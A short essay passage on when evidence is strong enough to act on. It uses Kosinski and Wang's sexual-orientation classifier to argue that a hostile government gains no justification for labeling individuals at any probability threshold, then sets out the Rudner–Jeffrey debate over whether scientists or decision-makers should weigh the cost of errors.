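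Using the model to label individuals is a different case. Kosinski and Wang give an illustration with 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay. Among the 100 men the model rates highest, 47 are gay, and among the top ten, nine are. Meeting a 90% threshold would not justify a hostile government in labeling those ten, because the rule assumes that acting on a truth does some good. Such a government harms a gay man more by labeling him correctly than by overlooking him, so R is not positive and no probability is high enough.

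Philosophers have long disputed whether scientists should apply such a rule themselves. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they can't avoid it, since deciding that evidence is strong enough means deciding how bad a mistake would be. He thought a claim that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient needs more evidence than a claim about a batch of belt buckles. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to whoever has to act. His advice suits surprising results well when the probability is known, because a funding agency and a hospital can reasonably make opposite decisions based on the same 72%. Often the probability isn't known. If scientists can only say that it is between 60% and 95%, the agency can still go ahead, but the hospital can't tell whether the result meets its threshold.
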